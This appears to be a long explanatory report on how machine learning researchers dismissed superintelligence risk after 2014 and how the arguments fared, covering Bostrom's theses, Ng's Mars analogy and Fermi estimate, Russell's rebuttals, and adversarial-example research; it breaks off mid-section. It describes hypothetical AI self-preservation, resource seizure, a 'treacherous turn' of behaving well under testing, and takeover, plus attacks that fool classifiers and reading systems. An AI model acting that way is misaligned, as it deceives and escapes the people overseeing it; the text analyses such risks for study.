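# How machine learning researchers dismissed superintelligence risk after 2014, and what became of their arguments

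## The 2014 warnings and the field they reached

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all areas of thought. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, published a book about what would follow if somebody built one, and he concluded that human extinction was a plausible outcome. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave similar warnings to a far larger audience in 2014 and early 2015. Many prominent AI researchers answered that the danger did not merit concern, or not yet. They gave several reasons, and later evidence bears on each of them differently.

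Some of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically destroy its future prospects. The second part covers a world where people survive but have permanently lost the chance of anything better. The book defines superintelligence more loosely, as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many areas, and Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of the book, points out that Bostrom concedes the vagueness. Human-level AI, the milestone that would come first, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary between surveys.

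### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts with a 1965 observation by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom adds that human-level AI is not a natural stopping point and that progress might continue past it without a pause. If progress were fast enough, the first superintelligence might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could oppose it. The future would then depend on that system's goals.

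On goals, he relies on two theses from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published two years earlier. The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and such skill can serve more or less any end. A system could be brilliant and have no aim except to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible. To show that people are likely to build such a system, Bostrom needs the further premise that a simple goal like the digits of pi is technically much easier to put into a machine than a goal like human welfare. He spends much of the second half of the book on why human values would be so hard to write down or teach.

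The other thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same subgoals. Bostrom lists preserving themselves, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology, and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if its designers gave it no wish to live. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later made the same point with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee.) An agent has a similar reason to acquire resources, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

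Together, these can lead to human extinction without any malice. Humans depend on resources that such a system could use for something else, are made of atoms it could use, and might try to switch it off. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, gave a short version of this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014. He explained that the worry was that a system would destroy people as a side effect of using everything available to pursue its goal, not that it would "wake up" and turn on them.

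Choosing a better goal may not solve the problem, because even a reasonable-sounding goal can go wrong. In machine learning, the goal is usually an objective function, the quantity that a system is trained or built to maximise. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, which satisfies the instruction better than telling jokes would. If it is forbidden to interfere with the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the general task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bostrom used a broader term, the "control problem".

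Another reply is to test the system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom thinks this fails for a sufficiently intelligent system, because one with bad goals would also have reason to behave well during testing. He calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". He also imagines how engineers might miss the danger. Over some decades, self-driving vehicles and military robots become smarter and have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes that smarter means safer, and the people who predicted disaster have a record of being wrong. He thinks this lesson holds for weak systems but not for those capable enough to plan around their overseers. Since nobody could correct a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage, the first one would need to have a solution in place beforehand.

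One can accept both theses and still reject the conclusion. Bostrom says that the reasoning leaves some points unresolved. The conclusion depends heavily on a single system pulling far ahead. If several systems of comparable power developed at the same time, laws and economic penalties might restrain each of them, much as they restrain a rich foundation whatever its founder intended. He allows that competition between such systems could also change how much any of them gained by seizing resources. Someone could also accept his account of what a bad goal would do but think that engineers would notice the goal in time.

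The argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he was not claiming a breakthrough was near. He thought it "somewhat likely" that machines would surpass human brains sometime this century. He noted that since the 1940s people had tended to expect intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had receded by a year every year. Muehlhauser reported that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. They argued for starting early because the safety work might take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Bostrom wrote that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but he considered the default view, that people could safely ignore the subject for now, much worse.

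### How the warning spread

Hawking joined the warnings in May 2014 with *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an opinion piece in the British newspaper The Independent prompted by the film *Transcendence*. It said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Hawking wrote it with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, so a leading AI researcher was involved from the start. They complained that there was little serious research outside four small non-profit institutes, including Bostrom's. Late that year Hawking went further and suggested that advanced AI could mean the end of the human race, as TechRadar's *Scared of robots* recounts.

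Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom by Khatchadourian (2015). Bostrom had already thanked Musk in the book's acknowledgements for helpful discussions. He also thanked Russell there, as well as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

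Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them on 28 January 2015 while answering readers' questions on Reddit, as reported in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). His warning was the mildest. He said machines would first take over many jobs, which could be good if people managed it well, and that only a few decades later would their intelligence be "strong enough to be a concern". He added that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted his view with that of Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, who had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks.

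### Puerto Rico and the open letter

By then a good part of the field had already met to discuss the risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 with Tegmark as its president, held a closed conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no journalists, and nobody could publish a participant's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, on law and ethics, and on how and when anyone might create human-level AI. It also lists one titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. Most of the scientific organising committee were AI researchers, including Horvitz, Russell, DeepMind's three founders, and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google.

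This was a change from 2008 and 2009, when Horvitz, as president of the field's main professional association, convened a panel on long-term risk whose members came away mostly sceptical. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the panel, described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Selman was also on the organising committee in Puerto Rico and gave a talk in the session on the intelligence explosion.

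The conference led to an open letter calling for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and they wanted research in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods. By 11 January 2015 over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, and the total later passed 11,000. The prominent names listed with the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, as well as the heads of AI research at several large companies and many senior professors. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for research grants, saying he wanted to help keep AI beneficial for humanity.

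Not all these signatories shared Bostrom's view. The letter's four paragraphs refer to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and never use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Someone who thought Bostrom's scenario absurd could sign in good conscience because self-driving cars ought to be reliable. Horvitz signed, as did Oren Etzioni, the head of a research institute in Seattle, who also called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". The letter still aroused suspicion, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) found it necessary to reject the label "anti-AI" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda that accompanied it.

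### Machine learning in 2014 and 2015

The warnings reached researchers when their work was going better than it ever had. Deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data, had been around for decades without working very well. According to Khatchadourian, large collections of data and cheap video-game processors changed that from about 2010, without any great theoretical discovery. Speech recognition, face recognition and translation all improved quickly. Much of this was supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, people misidentified about 5 per cent of the pictures and Google's network misidentified 4.8 per cent.

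Progress was faster than specialists expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision and learning at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to last at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio held that the system associated pictures with words but understood nothing. He conceded that human intelligence might also turn out to be association, in which case he would be wrong.

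Companies were buying whole laboratories and hiring new PhDs so fast that academics feared for their own departments. Google acquired DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Weeks earlier, DeepMind's researchers had published results from a single system that learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise the score. The system beat all earlier programs at six of the games and outplayed people at three. DeepMind's founders sold on the condition that an ethics board would oversee the work as it drew closer to general AI.

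People who worked with these systems every day also knew how little they could do, and a system that could outwit humanity seemed far off to them. DeepMind's program did very poorly at any task that required long-range planning or knowledge of the world, and robots could barely open doors. Machine learning systems were also brittle, meaning they tended to fail badly when inputs differed slightly from those seen in training.

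Researchers also had a historical reason to avoid the subject. AI had gone through two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed after disappointed expectations. After the second, Bostrom writes, even academics came to treat "AI" as an unwanted epithet. Researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision or speech, where they could show results, and serious people avoided speculating about thinking machines. Turing, Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had all raised the question of control by the 1960s, but most of the field's founders, and most of their successors, had written nothing about risk. Those who did think about the social effects of AI in 2015 mostly focused on nearer problems, such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. Several of these were later counted among "present harms", the damage that AI systems already do through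 discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and job loss.

### The main figures, and what counts as a change of mind

Seven researchers recur in the argument that followed.

- Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to start Google's deep learning project, became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014.
- Yann LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory.
- Yoshua Bengio led a deep learning group at the Université de Montréal.
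- Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto and Google, had been a central figure in deep learning for decades, and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Bengio.
- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at Stanford and then for many years at MIT, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.
- Oren Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.
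- Stuart Russell, co-author with Norvig of the field's standard textbook, was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI and the best-known critic of his colleagues' dismissals.

LeCun, Bengio, Hinton, Etzioni and Russell are all on the institute's list of prominent signatories. Ng and Brooks are not.

In this report, a dismissal is a public claim by a researcher that risk from superintelligence does not warrant concern or work now. Predicting that superintelligence is decades away is not by itself a dismissal, though the two can be hard to tell apart. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected the kind of AI they were discussing "no sooner than 2070". But when Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control it, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

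Some researchers have since withdrawn their dismissals, while others have softened or reaffirmed them. To withdraw a dismissal is to say later that it was wrong. To soften one is to keep it while making real concessions, such as granting that the risk deserves some research now while still thinking it remote. To reaffirm one is to repeat it in substance, even with new examples. These words apply to claims more than to people, since someone can give up a forecast about timing and still hold that machines will never have a motive to harm anyone. The best evidence is the researcher's own statements. A signature on a joint letter is weaker evidence, as the range of views among the January 2015 signatories suggests. None of the three words applies to a researcher who has merely stopped talking about the subject.

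## The argument that superintelligence was too distant to work on

Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal of the period in February 2015, the year after he joined Baidu, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and pollution might then be killing them there, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He added that he worried more about AI's effect on jobs.

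The comparison combines three claims. The first is that the danger is very far off. Ng said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. The second is that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Ng said, "I don't know how to productively work on that". The third is his claim that no "realistic path" led from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turned evil. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, engineers might expect a dam to fail in a hundred years and already know how to strengthen it.

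### Later versions of the comparison

Ng repeated the Mars comparison for years. Garling (2015), in *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, asked him for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng said that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, if people invented a technology that nobody had heard of yet. But he likened worrying about this to worrying about Mars, and asked how anyone could do that productively when "we've never set foot on the planet". In the same answer he said that he did not know what would happen in five years. If so, he had little basis for placing the danger hundreds of years away rather than fifty.

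He gave his mildest version of the argument at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he allowed that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about and said he did not object to people forming committees to study the question, but he did not want to be on one. This is little more than a preference about how to spend his own time, and Russell could have agreed with most of it.

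Ng was harsher on the question site Quora, while still at Baidu. He wrote in *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* that fears of "evil killer AI" were already causing policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". By late 2017 he had added to the comparison that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", as quoted by Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) in *AI's Promise and Risks*. They were writing about autonomous weapons, a different danger that does not require superintelligence. People used the phrase "killer robots" for both dangers, and it was often unclear which one Ng was dismissing.

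In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, a blog post called *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* used Ng's own joke about Mars to mock him.

### Distance and preparation time

Russell's best-known reply, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), imagines that people detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argues that they would start an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to develop. The right time to start work on a problem therefore depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

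Russell had made a similar point three years earlier against Oren Etzioni, who treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Ng could fairly object that astronomers in Russell's example have already seen the asteroid and measured its orbit, while nobody has done anything similar for superintelligence. The example shows only that distance alone is a bad reason to wait. Russell also objected that the Mars comparison relies on the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars in the first place. But companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan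 to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they got there.

The two problems also differ in how much warning they would give. Overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly and visibly, so people there could respond as it grew worse. A superintelligence with the decisive advantage Bostrom describes would give people no such chance. Ng's claim that there is "plenty of time" depends on AI giving similar warning. Someone who expects slow progress with many visible failures can reasonably assume this, but the assumption needs a separate argument because the Mars comparison does not support it.

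Suppose, to use invented numbers, that making superintelligence safe takes 20 years of research, and that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in year 15, a 30 per cent chance in year 45 and a 50 per cent chance in year 100. The average wait is 66.5 years, more than three times as long as the research takes. Research that starts in year *s* finishes in year *s* + 20, and the chance of being too late is the chance that superintelligence arrives before that year.

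| When the research happens | When it finishes | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| All of it from now | Year 20 | 20% |
| All of it from year 30 | Year 50 | 50% |
| Ten years' worth now, the rest from year 30 | Year 40 | 20% |
| All of it from ten years before superintelligence arrives | Ten years too late | 100% |

The calculation depends on the probability that superintelligence arrives before the research is finished, not on the average wait. Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably a century away can therefore still have a good reason to start now. The last row shows the case where people wait for an unmistakable sign and get one ten years before superintelligence.

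Ng's critics held roughly this position. Russell wrote in Scientific American that there were probably decades to plan. In a March 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view in similar terms. According to the commenter, the institute thought that uncertainty meant nobody should be confident of having enough time.

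The example doesn't show how many people should do the research. In 2015 someone could have fully accepted the example and still thought that a few dozen specialists were enough, and that Ng was right to work on speech recognition.

Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026, so Ng's figure of hundreds of years had not been proved wrong, but it looks much less plausible than it did. By 2026 AI systems could do long stretches of skilled work without help, and expert opinion had begun to change earlier. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, was much closer than previously estimated. The researchers who talk to Russell are not a random sample, but a shift among all of them is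 still notable. He added that it was far better to prepare now and turn out to have time to spare than to prepare too late.

### Whether anyone could do useful work yet

The case for starting early fails if early research is useless. In the example, suppose nobody can learn anything about controlling a superintelligence until year 30, because nobody knows before then what kind of system it will be. The research then finishes in year 50 however early people start. Ng's claim that early research is useless is therefore the most important of his three, because if it is true, neither the asteroid analogy nor the arithmetic refutes his argument.

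Some of the people most worried about AI thought Ng had a point. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that his remark about not knowing how to work on the problem productively seemed accurate, in the usual sense of "productive", even for someone who had looked into the subject. Another objected that comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars implied that working on it was absurd, which is a stronger claim than not knowing how to do it.

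Useful work turned out to be possible within a few years, and Ng has praised some of it. In a December 2023 letter to readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, he credited reinforcement learning from human feedback, among other techniques, with making chatbots very good at avoiding accidental harm. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a reward function learns to imitate their ratings, and further training pushes the model towards outputs the function scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on long-term safety, published an early form of the method in 2017, two years after Ng first made the Mars comparison. They tried it on simulated robots and Atari games.

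This history also fits Ng's view that some safety work has to wait for the technology, because the method became important only once there were large language models to apply it to. The method also relies on people being able to judge the outputs, and nobody knows whether it would work on a system much more intelligent than the people rating it. Its success with chatbots therefore does not show that anyone in 2017 was making progress on superintelligence itself.

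The third row of the table shows a middle case, in which researchers can do half the work in advance. Starting early then brings the chance of being too late back down to 20 per cent, as low as if they could do all of it. With other dates the benefit would be smaller, but the case for starting early does not depend on all of the research being possible now.

In 2015 Ng had said he did not know how to do productive research on the risk, but by 2023 he was recommending some. In his own statement to the Senate, he called for funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to set out the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe and estimate how likely each step was. This would still be research on the risk, although he wanted it partly to show which worries were unrealistic.

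### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ng had technical reasons for seeing no path from the systems of 2015 to human-level AI. He said this would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and gave machine translation as an example. English-to-Chinese systems had by then processed nearly all the existing parallel texts, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. In September he told Fortune (2015) that computers had only "incredibly rudimentary algorithms" for unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, while people seemed to be amazing at it. On Quora he pointed out that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which runs short of labelled examples. After leaving Baidu in 2017, he told a Harvard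 Business Review event that he saw no "clear path" for AI to surpass human-level intelligence, according to Juejin's *AI expert*.

Russell's 2023 statement lists machine translation, Ng's example, among the tasks at which deep learning had reached roughly human-level performance. Ng was right that machines needed far more text than people do, and Russell made the same observation about language models, which have been trained on thousands of times more text than any human being has taken in. But more data and larger networks made up the difference, so translation did not require a machine that learned as efficiently as a person.

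Researchers who say they see no path are reporting what they know at the time, which is weak evidence about when someone will find one. Ng came close to admitting this on Quora, where he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough and that "none of us can predict when there will be one".

Rodney Brooks had suggested that intelligent machines were centuries away. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) answered him with Russell's favourite illustration, which comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Russell remarked that someone can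 see how to do a thing within hours of an authority calling it impossible.

Ng's claim closely parallels Rutherford's because both men were judging the methods of their time. Rutherford was talking about firing particles such as protons at atoms, which used more energy than it released, and he was right that this method would never generate power. Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which physicists had discovered only the year before. Ng was talking about "the stuff we work on today". An expert can be right that current methods won't reach a goal and still be badly wrong about how long it will take to reach.

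People sometimes read too much into this story. They remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, and rarely tell stories about physicists who correctly doubted other machines. AI researchers had a long record of promising too much, as the two AI winters showed, so a 2015 forecaster who looked only at the history of AI would have had good reason to expect delays. The bomb also came almost twelve years after the idea. Szilard did not demonstrate that splitting uranium releases neutrons until March 1939, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. That was a fair amount of warning, though less than the 20 years in the example above.

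Physicists also disagreed about atomic power. UnHerd describes an educated layperson in the 1930s, who would have found Rutherford on one side and Frederick Soddy, an equally serious authority, on the other. The layperson had no good way to tell who was right, so the reasonable response was to give atomic power a moderate probability, which was enough to make it worth thinking about.

Experts who agree that something is unlikely can have very different probabilities in mind. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts a conversation about chain reactions between the physicists Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi, some years after Szilard's idea. Fermi called them a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked for a number, Fermi said 10 per cent, which Rabi did not consider remote.

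### Ng's one in ten million

Eight years after the Mars comparison, Ng put a number on his own view. On 6 December 2023 he and Russell both took part in a US Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, did not mention Mars. He proposed a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an event into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them together. He applied this to the scenario of an AI taking over and causing human extinction within the next 100 years:

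- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Asked to reduce carbon emissions, for instance, it might decide that killing everyone was the best way. Ng put this at less than 0.1 per cent.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice the rogue system and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this at less than 1 per cent.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons. He again put this at less than 1 per cent.

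Multiplying 0.1%, 1% and 1% gives a probability of 1 in 10 million per century. Ng wrote that, at that rate, this cause would be expected to make humans extinct in about a billion years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said he meant it to illustrate the method, not to give a definitive answer. He said he had made "debatable assumptions" and that more rigorous study would produce a better estimate. He also said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. Criticism of the arithmetic therefore does not refute a forecast he was committed to, but it does show how little confidence anyone should put in a very small number obtained this way.

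Multiplying the three figures works only if each one is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A 1 per cent chance that other AI systems miss a rogue one may be reasonable in general but too low once a top system has gone rogue despite its developers' efforts. Other companies may have trained their systems in much the same way, so several of them may have the same flaw. A system able to hide from its rivals is also likely to be better than average at getting weapons. If the second figure is then 50 per cent and the third 10 per cent, and Ng's first figure stays at 0.1 per cent, the result is 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his.

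The other weakness is that the whole model could be wrong. Extinction might happen in a way the three steps leave out, such as through many systems acting together or through a system that was not among the leaders. Ng named the assumption about top systems as one of the debatable ones. If there is a 99 per cent chance that his model is right, and a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong, in which case the true risk is 5 per cent, the total risk is 0.99 × 1 in 10 million, plus 0.01 × 5%, or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so making Ng's three figures ten times smaller would barely change the total.

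The 50, 10, 1 and 5 per cent are invented, like the dates in the earlier example, and are not estimates of the actual risk. They show only how sensitive the result is to assumptions that nobody can check. If a sceptic put the risk in the case where Ng's model fails at 0.01 per cent instead of 5, the total would drop to about 1 in a million. That is still about ten times Ng's figure, but few people would worry about it.

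Ng's figure of a billion years assumes the same risk in every century, but the risk from AI could change a great deal as the systems that matter to Bostrom's argument appear. Those systems did not exist in 2023. Ng based his first figure partly on how the systems of the time behaved, and he thought they were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

He had tested this himself. In the letter to readers, he described giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that humans were the biggest cause of them. In numerous attempts with different prompts, it never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. This is evidence against the crudest version of the worry, in which a machine takes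 an instruction literally because it does not understand what people want. It is much weaker evidence about a century of more capable systems, because a system could pass such a test and still make Bostrom's treacherous turn later.

Ng's strongest point in the statement is about the burden of proof. He wrote that most arguments for extinction from AI "boil down to 'it could happen'", and that he could no more disprove them than he could prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead aliens to find and destroy humanity. He is right that bare possibility is not an argument. Anyone could apply the calculation about model error to the aliens, assigning a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about them and a 5 per cent risk in that case, and arrive at the same 1 in 2,000, so the figures need reasons behind them. Russell had accepted much the same standard in 2014, when he wrote that nobody had to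 prove AI would end the world, but that there did have to be a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

Bostrom did give reasons, and Ng's three steps do not quite match them. Ng's rogue system has to pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity. If the instrumental convergence argument is right, the goal need not be about people at all, and the first step should be the chance that a very capable system has almost any badly chosen long-term goal, which Ng did not estimate.

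## The argument that deep learning was too narrow and brittle

Ng saw no path from the systems of 2015 to dangerous ones, and many of his colleagues had detailed reasons to agree. The people who built these systems found it hard to imagine one outwitting humanity, because a network did one task, needed an enormous number of examples to learn it, and sometimes failed in ways that no person would.

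### How an image classifier learned

An image classifier turned the brightness values of a picture's pixels into a probability for each of a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "ostrich". These values passed through layers of units. Each unit multiplied the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, added up the results and passed on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The weights started out random, so an untrained network's answers were meaningless.

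To train the network, engineers fed in a labelled photograph and measured the error, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. A method called backpropagation then calculated how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and every weight moved a little to reduce the error. Each weight *w* became *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After many passes through more than a million photographs, the network also gave good answers for pictures it had not been trained on.

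This procedure could only make a network better at labelling pictures. The finished network did not remember the previous picture and could not act on anything, and engineers had to collect new examples and train it again before it could recognise a new kind of object. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) called this approach pattern recognition and contrasted it with building a model of the world, which lets people explain what they see, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. Bostrom's argument is about systems that plan, and it was not obvious that a more accurate classifier would be any closer to planning.

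### Brooks on performance and competence

The most sweeping version of the argument is Rodney Brooks's November 2014 essay on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that a network could pick out pictures with cats in them, but that this hardly helped it to know what "catness" is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. His company's Roomba, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot, did not distinguish people from other obstacles. He argued that to do evil, a machine would need an intent of its own, a deep understanding of people, and hands or tools good enough to beat them. He thought each of these was much harder than making an aircraft land on a branch, which had taken engineers over a century, and he did not expect faster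 computers to supply any of them.

The salamander example was already doubtful. Lake and colleagues noted in 2016 that other researchers had used the internal features of image networks to predict people's judgments of how similar two pictures were, so the networks had learned something about which objects resemble each other.

Brooks's more lasting contribution, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), was to distinguish between doing a task well and having the general ability that this would indicate in a person. Someone who looks at a photograph and says "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, and would not mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby. The 2014 image-labelling network could produce the same phrase, but it could not point to the baby or tell a baby from such a collage. Chess programs beat every human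 player but could not explain why one move was better than another. Brooks argued that people who watched a machine perform assumed it had the competence that a human who performed that way would have, and so greatly overestimated it.

### Pictures and paragraphs

Experiments gave this distinction considerable support. The most famous began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would change its answer. They found such a change for every network they studied and every picture they tried, and the changes were very hard to see. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

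These failures came from the specific changes made to the images, not from poor picture quality. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half right. A carefully chosen change about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, though the rate varied from 2 per cent to 87 per cent depending on the pair of models.

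In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If someone changes every input by a tiny amount *ε*, always in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by *ε* × *m* × *n*. A small colour picture has about 150,000 input values. If the weights average 0.01 (an invented figure) and each input changes by 0.007, too little to see, the total grows by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.03.

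Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but the team argued that they behave similarly because engineers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. This gave the team a fast way to build adversarial examples. Using the same calculus as in training, they held the weights fixed and changed the pixels in the direction that increased the error. One digit classifier misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

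"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they worked well on ordinary images but failed on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. The paper still defended deep learning. It called criticism of deep networks for this weakness "somewhat misguided", since they could at least represent functions that resist such alterations, while simpler linear models could not. Including adversarial examples in the training reduced the error rate on them to 17.9 per cent, but the model still assigned high confidence to its remaining wrong answers.

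Image classifiers reacted to changes that did not matter, but reading systems had almost the opposite weakness and ignored differences that did. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a standard test in which a program answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They wrote rules that turned a question into a false but irrelevant statement, had paid workers correct the grammar, and added the statement to the end of the paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the system correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

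The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answer. That drop overstates the gap between the systems and people, because the researchers tried up to five sentences on each question and counted the one that lowered the score most. With a single randomly chosen sentence, the systems still lost about 29 points on average, while people lost 3.4.

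### Games, and how much practice they took

DeepMind's Atari system looked more like the agents in Bostrom's book because it acted towards a goal. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colours or shapes on the screen would devastate the system's performance unless the network was retrained.

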